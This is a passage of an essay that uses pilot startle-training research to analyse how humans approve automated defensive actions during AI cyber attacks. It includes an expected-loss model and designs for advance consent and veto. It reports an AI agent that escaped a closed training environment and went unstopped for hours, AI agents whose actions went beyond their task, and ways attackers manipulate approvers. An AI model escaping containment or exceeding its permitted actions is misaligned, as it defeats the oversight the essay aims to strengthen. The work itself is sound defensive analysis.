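Early use of COOL doesn't explain every poor response. The two pilots with usable recordings who banked too far in the flap scenario had not started reading out instruments. They may have been thinking about the routine, or the groups may have differed by chance. The pilots had learned COOL the same day and knew the researchers were testing it, which may have made them too eager to use it. Even so, clearly instructing them to fly first was not enough.

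The same research group then developed the shorter ABC, which makes flying the aeroplane part of the routine. Piras and colleagues taught it to 13 pilots and compared them with 12 who hadn't learned it, again using the flap and cargo emergencies. ABC had no significant effect on stress, mental effort or whether pilots avoided the full landing flap setting, the only decision measured. The researchers didn't repeat the measures of immediate flying used to test COOL, so we don't know whether the new order of steps solved the problem.

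The timing of the routine matters most when a pilot has only seconds to act. It is safest to start the routine after making the flight path safe, which in some emergencies takes a separate, well-practised response. The Colgan captain first pulled too soon for any routine to have prevented it, but a pause might have helped him to stop pulling afterwards. On Air France 447, a pilot who held the nose still would have had time for several slow breaths in the first minute, but taking them while the nose kept rising would have lost time.

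### Liking a routine and using it

Pilots' opinions are a poor substitute for these measurements. The pilots who learned COOL typically rated its usefulness at 4 out of 5, even though they flew less well in the first moments. They rated it lowest in the cargo emergency, so they may have noticed part of the problem. Pilots rated ABC more useful than COOL in that emergency (7.0 against 5.2 out of 10), although ABC had no measurable effect on performance. The COOL ratings came from different pilots in the earlier trial and were converted from a five-point scale.

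Surveys are still useful for finding out whether pilots remember a routine on a real flight. In 2017, a large European airline introduced the reset routine that grew out of the EASA study. Its pilots learn to use the routine once the flight path is under control and before they identify the failure. Vlaskamp and colleagues interviewed ten of the airline's pilots for a 2024 paper, then surveyed 239 pilots for *Recovery from startle and surprise* (Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, 2025).

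Of the 217 pilots who had experienced startle or surprise in flight, 85 (39%) had used the routine. That share probably understates how often pilots choose it, because some were recalling events from before 2017. Few of those 85 pilots completed the whole routine. About 70% checked on their colleague and a similar share took deep breaths, but only 22% announced a reset.

Most users (71 of 85) called the routine moderately or very useful, and the largest reported improvement was lower stress. Depending on the question, 4% to 14% said it had made something worse, such as their heart rate or their decisions. In the interviews, one crew credited the routine with helping them notice a warning light they had missed. Another pilot, who had been full of adrenaline, said, "I don't see where to fit it in".

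These answers probably make the routine look better than it is. Only about 7% of the airline's pilots took part, instructors were over-represented, and two of the researchers worked for the airline. The researchers also did not measure how the pilots flew.

Vlaskamp and colleagues describe a "startle paradox", in which a routine is hardest to use when it would help most. The survey supports only the first half of this. Pilots expected the routine to be hardest to use in an upset, but rated it among the least useful there, and about 10% thought it would do harm. They thought it most useful after a lightning strike or a failure with no clear cause, when a crew usually has time. The pilots may be underestimating how much a pause would help in an upset, as the researchers suspect, or they may be right that they need to act first. The researchers advise recovering the aeroplane first and then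 resetting before anything else goes wrong, which suits either view.

Sharma and Ganuthula also recommend startle training at the end of their analysis of incident reports, but they did not test any. They found that fatigue and high workload, which training may not fix, were more common in reports with startle-related words. Fatigue appeared in 4.2% of these reports and 2.3% of the others, and high workload appeared in 20.0% and 13.5%. Part of the link with workload may come from the search itself, because "overwhelmed" was one of the search terms. If tired pilots do react worse, better rosters may help airlines as much as teaching pilots a breathing exercise.

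### How long the benefit lasts and how far it carries

None of these trials has shown a benefit weeks or months after training. Landman and colleagues trained and tested pilots in the same session in their trials of varied practice, stall training and COOL, as Piras and colleagues did with ABC. Gillen called for research over longer intervals. Pilots who use the reset routine years after learning it have clearly remembered it, but that doesn't show whether it improves their responses. Vlaskamp and colleagues mention informal feedback that pilots from the EASA study often did not use the routine they had learned on later flights, even when it would have been appropriate.

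The evidence that training carries over to new events is somewhat better. Varied practice helped a great deal in an emergency that pilots had never seen but that depended on the same principles of speed and uneven thrust. It had no clear effect on the unrelated airspeed failure. COOL improved decisions in emergencies that differed from the practice ones, so a general routine may carry over more widely, at least for decisions that can wait. After PPLA training, pilots scored similarly in two very different scenarios, though the extra practice may explain some of that.

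All of these tests were done in simulators, soon after researchers or instructors had talked about emergencies. To find out whether the training lasts, an airline could teach a routine to a randomly chosen half of its pilots, then include an unannounced emergency in every pilot's regular simulator session six months later. It would need to score both the first few seconds of flying and the decisions that follow, because COOL improved pilots' decisions but seems to have harmed their immediate response.

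## Approving a defensive action during an unexpected AI attack

Suppose a retailer's security software reports at 3 a.m. that an AI system has broken into the company's network. The software could isolate the forty machines that seem affected, including the one that takes payments, but company rules require a person to approve this first. It sends a request to the manager on duty. This approver must judge an unexpected warning that may be false and, like a pilot, may respond late, respond wrongly or not respond at all.

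### How much time an attack leaves

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how well AI models can attack computer networks. Its hardest test so far, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberate weakness. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

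AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. So we can't infer from these times how long an attack on a real company would take. They do suggest that a whole attack can last for hours, which would leave plenty of time to ask for consent if the company detected it early. If the company detected it late, the remaining steps might take only minutes.

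Breakout time is how long an intruder who has entered one machine takes to reach another. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a design for autonomous cyber defence, cites an average of 29 minutes and a fastest recorded time of 27 seconds. A manager with a phone can usually answer a request for approval within 29 minutes, but could hardly do so within 27 seconds.

Carrying out the decision also takes time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company contains and monitors its own models. A central system tracks the models in OpenAI's research and, according to the company's *Control Room*, halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI built this system to stop its own models, not an intruder in someone else's network, but the example is still helpful because the 35 seconds begin only after someone or something has decided to act.

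In an incident at OpenAI two months earlier, stopping an AI agent took much longer than acknowledging the alert about it. On 20 September 2026, the agent reached the internet from a closed training environment. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent first got a question through. Three minutes later, someone at the company confirmed seeing the alert. The run should have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and employees had to end it manually about two and a half hours after the alert. The timeline doesn't show that surprise caused the delay.

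### What researchers have tested

Researchers have tested parts of the approver's job. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), 167 security analysts each sorted 25 suspicious emails, and one group could see an AI agent's verdicts and reasons. The work was routine, with no emergency. The agent's verdicts on these emails were all correct, so the trial could not measure whether analysts would have trusted a wrong one.

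*Bounded Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which 80 software and IT workers, recruited online, each spent 40 rounds choosing which part of a network to defend against a live AI attacker. They knew from the start that they were under attack and chose the defence themselves instead of approving one that software had proposed.

*Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) lists work by Deline and colleagues on what causes analysts stress in simulated cyber-attacks, and on how their own stress ratings relate to physiological measures. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes a 40-person study of how analysts judge alerts, but leaves it for future work.

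A direct test would send approvers genuine and false requests, some with notice and some without, and record what they approved and how quickly. No such experiment seems to have been published, though one may exist, perhaps as part of a military or company exercise. For now, any conclusion about how surprise affects approvers has to be inferred from studies of pilots.

### From stall warning to approval request

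A pilot's response to a warning has five stages, and each has a counterpart for the approver.

| Stage | Pilot with a stall warning | Approver with a request to isolate machines |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hears the warning among other alarms | Spots the request among routine alerts, or wakes to a phone call |
| Believe | Judges whether the warning is genuine | Judges whether the attack is genuine |
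| Explain | Works out that the wing is near a stall | Works out what the intruder has reached, and whether an innocent cause would fit |
| Choose | Lowers the nose or treats the warning as false | Approves, refuses or asks for more evidence |
| Act | Moves the controls and feels the aeroplane respond | Gives an answer, which software then carries out |

The last stage is physically much easier for the approver, but the result is harder to see. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) notes that a firewall error can stop an approved action from working, and recommends recording the decision and the technical result separately. Otherwise, the approver may believe the software has contained an attack that is still spreading.

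The approver's situation is most like the pilot's in the middle stages, when the approver has to believe the alarm and explain it. Serious attacks are rare at any one company, and stalls are rare in any one pilot's career, so neither person has much experience with them. Both have also experienced false alarms. Most crews who heard a stall warning after losing their speed readings in cruise thought it was irrelevant, and an approver who has dismissed ninety false alerts has good reason to expect the next one to be false.

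The evidence may also conflict, as it did on the 737 MAX, where the pilots' displays disagreed. *SecODD* (2026), a proposal for limiting what autonomous defences may do, gives a hypothetical case in which staff are moving files on an important server as planned. Software detects thousands of files being renamed, which is typical of ransomware (malicious software that locks files until the owner pays). An approver who sees the alarm but also sees normal sales must choose between two frames, and needs to know whether anyone has scheduled such a move.

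#### Where the comparison breaks down

Martin attributes impairment mainly to fear, which suggests that an approver, who is in no bodily danger, should be less impaired than a pilot. The prospect of losing a job or shutting down a hospital's systems is frightening too, but we don't know if it has a similar effect. Startle probably matters little, because its after-effects fade within about a minute and an approver may take ten minutes to decide. Landman's account applies better to approvers, because people can lose their frame for understanding a situation without being in danger.

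An approver also has no aircraft to control, so a startled reaction can't cause a stall. If the attack is slow, the approver may be able to pause without making the situation worse. But a pilot is already awake and at the controls, while an approver may be asleep or in a meeting. So we can't learn much about how long an approver would take from the few seconds that surprise added to pilots' responses in simulators.

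Some approvers can get more help than a pilot can. A large company may have a room full of analysts, and one of them may know about the file move. At a small company at night, the approver may have nobody to ask.

The most important difference is that an attacker can manipulate the evidence. Nobody intended Air France 447's speed probes to ice up or its stall warning to stop as the stall got worse. An intruder could deliberately mislead approvers in a similar way, for example by making an isolated machine look healthy. It could also set off false alarms until approvers stop believing them, or make harmless activity look dangerous so that the company shuts down its own service. None of the pilot experiments included an opponent, so error rates during an attack may be higher than those the experiments found.

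### Approving too quickly

Surprise can also make people act too soon, as Air France 447's pilot did when he raised the nose at once.

An approval request makes it easy to act before checking whether the action is needed, because it supplies both an explanation and an action. Pilots under stress tend to adopt the first interpretation that comes to mind, and for an approver that may be the one in the request. An alarmed manager could approve a shutdown within seconds and only then wonder whether it was necessary. No experiment seems to have tested whether surprise affects approvers this way.

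People approve many bad requests even when they are calm. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an AI agent doing ordinary computer tasks. Those who approved actions case by case let through 96 of the 238 requests (40%) that went beyond the agent's task. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. User review contributed to 105 of the cases. In 80 of those, users had switched on a mode that approves everything, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in one session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

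Fatigue of this kind has a different cause from surprise. Unlike a surprised reviewer, who knows the request is unusual, a tired one assumes it is like all the others. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or pressure to finish work rather than growing trust. It suggests that prompts should show whether an action is reversible. This would probably help a surprised approver too, because reversibility is what they most need to know before answering quickly.

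A hasty approval has nearly the same result as automatic action, a few seconds later. It can't leave a company much worse off if the software would have had the same powers without an approver. But companies tend to reserve the most drastic actions for human consent because they assume a person will check them. If the person doesn't check, the software has in effect gained powers that the company would never have let it use alone.

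### When consent is worth the wait

We can work out when asking for consent pays by comparing it with letting the software act at once. The comparison needs seven quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Chance that the attack is real |
| r | Share of false alarms that the approver rejects |
| W | Cost of acting on a false alarm |
| m | Share of real attacks on which the approver refuses to act |
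| c | Loss per second while a real attack continues |
| T | Seconds spent waiting for consent |
| L | Loss if the approver refuses to act on a real attack |

Automatic action causes no extra loss if the attack is real, but it causes a loss of W if the alarm is false. Its expected loss is therefore (1 − p)W.

With an approver, the company still pays W for the false alarms that the approver lets through, which adds (1 − p)(1 − r)W. If the attack is real, the approver either consents after a delay, at a cost of cT, or refuses, at a cost of L. These add p[(1 − m)cT + mL]. Asking is better when its total cost is lower, and the inequality simplifies to:

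(1 − p)rW > p[(1 − m)cT + mL]

The left side is the harm avoided by rejecting false alarms, and the right side is the harm caused by delay and wrongful refusals. The time needed to carry out the action, such as OpenAI's 35 seconds, doesn't appear because it is the same with or without an approver.

In an invented example, one alarm in five is real (p = 0.2). Acting on a false alarm causes a loss of 100, each second of a real attack causes a loss of 1, and refusing to stop a real attack causes a loss of 1,000.

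| Approver | r | m | T | Saving | Price | Does asking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good judgement, one minute | 0.8 | 0.1 | 60 | 64 | 30.8 | Yes |
| Good judgement, ten minutes | 0.8 | 0.1 | 600 | 64 | 128 | No |
| Poor judgement, one minute | 0.4 | 0.3 | 60 | 32 | 68.4 | No |

If the approver has good judgement, asking is worthwhile as long as the answer comes within about 244 seconds, or four minutes. If the approver has poor judgement, asking does more harm than good even when the answer is instant, because wrongful refusals alone cause an average loss of 60, almost twice the saving. Training people to answer faster wouldn't help in this case, and a company that measured only response times wouldn't discover the problem.

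Surprise could affect several of these quantities. A hasty approver has a low T and a low m, but also a low r. If someone approves 95% of false alarms and every real attack, taking five seconds each time, asking for approval has a benefit of 4 and a harm of 1. The net benefit is small, and the approver prevents very little of the damage the company hired them to prevent. A confused approver may have a high T and a high m, which does much more harm.

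Whether to ask for approval depends as much on the alarm's accuracy as on the person approving. In a simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), software that isolated machines automatically took 16 actions a day, 2 of them on harmless activity. If we take this to mean that 7 in 8 alarms are real, and keep the other values for the good, fast approver, the loss that asking prevents falls to 10 and the loss it causes rises to 135. A wrongful action would have to cause a loss of more than about 1,350, instead of 100, to justify asking.

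The formula is simpler than any real attack. It assumes that losses grow steadily, but an intruder may do nothing for days and then copy a whole database in a minute. It treats a refusal as final, although an approver could change their mind. It also treats each request separately, although every false alarm may make the approver a little less careful with the next. And p isn't fixed, because an attacker can lower it by creating false alarms. The formula is mainly useful for showing which numbers a company would have to measure.

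### What a person adds

The best argument for continuing to require consent is that wrongful action can do great harm. In the ten-minute example, asking becomes worthwhile if a wrongful shutdown does more than 200 units of harm instead of 100. For a payment system, the harm may realistically differ that much between a quiet night and the busiest shopping day of the year. For a hospital, the harm could include patients' deaths, which many managers would reasonably refuse to measure in the same units.

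People may also have information that the software lacks, for example that colleagues are moving files that night. They can phone someone to check, which is especially valuable when an intruder may control what appears on the screens. If software isolates machines automatically, an attacker who learns its rules can use it to shut down the company. An attacker can fool a person too, but will find it harder to predict what the person will check.

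The simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* gives some further support for requiring human consent. It compared policies on the same 73 attacks. When a person reviewed every alert, the defence contained 32 attacks, in a median of 28.7 minutes. With automatic containment, it contained 17, in a median of 8.9 minutes. The software closed some alerts about real attacks because it had judged them harmless.

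The reviewers were simulated and their delays came from an assumed pattern of working hours, so this isn't evidence that people judge alerts well. Automatic containment required 6 reviews a day, while reviewing everything required 76, the sort of load that leads people to approve without looking. Much of the automatic policy's loss came from letting software dismiss alerts, so a company could allow automatic isolation and still have a person review the dismissed alerts.

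Automatic defences can also fail. In the September incident at OpenAI, the automatic stop didn't work and staff had to end the run themselves. The slow response is a reason to improve the automatic stop, but without staff the run might not have been stopped.

### Consent in advance for reversible actions

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes that an accountable person authorise a set of defensive actions in advance, at a calmer time. The software may then take any action in this "action envelope" at full speed. The company must be able to undo each action within a tolerable time. Isolating a machine that is sending out stolen data would qualify. The software needs approval for any action outside the envelope, and can't take the action if there is no time to get approval.

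*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a design in which software can cut off a user's session or isolate an email on its own, but needs human authorisation to wipe data or destroy a login credential. For every action, the software must prepare a script that an analyst can run with one click to reverse it. It first tests each action on a simulated copy of the network to avoid mistakes such as isolating a server that every other machine depends on.

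In the formula, advance consent removes T and m for the actions it covers. It also removes the approver's judgement about the particular alarm, so false alarms have to be rejected by a rule, which may do this badly. In the permission experiment described above, some participants wrote rules in advance instead of approving actions one by one. Among the first 94 participants, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval did (95% confidence interval 10 to 40). Only 16 of those participants wrote rules, and none of them was defending a network. A security team with weeks to prepare would probably write better rules, but the result suggests that a decision made calmly in advance isn't necessarily a good one.

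Reversible actions can also do lasting harm. A company that takes its payment server offline can reconnect it in a second but won't recover the sales it lost in the meantime. For its example of the file move, *SecODD* recommends several limits. The software should need two independent signs of ransomware before it acts, and it should lose its authority to act when it has no information about planned changes or after repeated false alarms on the same kind of machine. Each limit reduces wrongful actions but means that the software will miss some real attacks or respond to them late.

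### Acting unless someone objects

Software can also act automatically but let a person stop or reverse it. The best-known precedent in aviation is automatic ground-collision avoidance, which the US Air Force introduced on its F-16 fighters in 2014. The system predicts the aeroplane's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aeroplane upright, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override the system at any time.

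An automatic ground collision avoidance system is useful when the pilot can't respond. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system pulled the aeroplane out of its dive. If the system had needed the pilot's consent, the aeroplane would have crashed. It also helps pilots who are conscious but disoriented, or too absorbed in a target to notice the ground.

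Its designers avoided most of the usual objections to automatic action. The system waits until almost the last moment, by which time an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so it rarely interferes with normal flying. They also ranked doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way above preventing collisions. In a mistaken recovery, the pilot usually loses a few seconds and some height, so W in the formula is small, while L is the loss of the aeroplane and its pilot.

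Network defence has few of these advantages. Defenders have no map of where an attack must end, so they will find it hard to define the last safe moment to act. An intruder might well try to trigger a shutdown deliberately, a risk that terrain doesn't pose to an aircraft's automatic recovery system. The precedent is strongest for narrow, reversible actions based on reliable evidence, and much weaker for shutting down a whole service.

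MCAS on the 737 MAX is the opposite precedent, because pilots could counter it but it kept starting again. A right to object helps little if people can't work out what the software is doing or how to stop it for good. An approver needs one obvious control that cancels the action and prevents it from restarting.

A veto mainly changes what happens when nobody answers. Suppose the approver is asleep. If silence counts as refusal, the expected loss in the example is 200 (a 20% chance of losing 1,000). If the software waits a minute and then acts, the expected loss is only 92, of which 80 comes from false alarms and 12 from the delay, so acting is better. If the loss from a wrongful shutdown is more than about 235, silence should count as refusal. A company could choose a different default for each action and hour of the day.

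An attacker can also exploit a veto window. If the system treats no reply as a refusal, an intruder can prevent the defensive action by blocking the approver's phone. If the system instead acts when it gets no reply, an intruder who wants the service shut down can use the defensive action to do it.

### Rehearsed first steps

An approver can learn a short routine, such as checking for planned work, confirming the alarm with an independent source, and then saying aloud what the company would lose by acting and by waiting. Any reversible containment that the company has authorised in advance should come first, just as pilots are safer if they stabilise the aeroplane before starting a routine of this kind.

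The pilot trials are mildly encouraging because the COOL routine helped with later decisions, and its apparent harm was to immediate flying, which an approver doesn't have to do. The routine's drawback is therefore mostly the time it takes. Suppose it adds 30 seconds to a one-minute response and raises the share of false alarms the approver rejects from 60% to 80%. In the example, this saves 16 and loses 5.4. If an attack can spread to another machine in 27 seconds, it could do so while the approver is still completing the routine.

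Drills should include false alarms and attacks that look harmless at first. If every alarm in a drill signals an attack, people will learn to approve quickly, and the drill will look like a success. Unannounced drills would be the fairest test, but they add interruptions, and an approver may mistake a real attack for another drill.

### A second approver

Whether adding a second approver makes the decision safer depends on the rule for combining the two answers. For example, two approvers with good judgement might receive the request together, answer within a minute and make independent mistakes.

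| Rule | False alarms rejected | Real attacks refused | Net benefit of asking, W = 100 | Net benefit of asking, W = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 80% | 10% | 33.2 | 65.2 |
| Either of two may approve | 64% | 1% | 37.3 | 62.9 |
| Both must approve | 96% | 19% | 29.1 | 67.5 |

Requiring both approvers to sign nearly doubles the share of real attacks that go unanswered, because either one can block the response. This rule is the worst option when a wrongful shutdown costs 100 and the best when it costs 150, so it suits destructive actions, such as wiping a server, better than temporary isolation. If the company asks the approvers one after the other, the wait also doubles.

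Assuming that two approvers will make mistakes independently is optimistic. Air France 447's three pilots faced the same misleading instruments, and none of them named the stall. Two managers looking at the same false dashboard may also make the same mistake. The second approver should check something the first can't see, for example by phoning the team that runs the server to ask if it is moving files.
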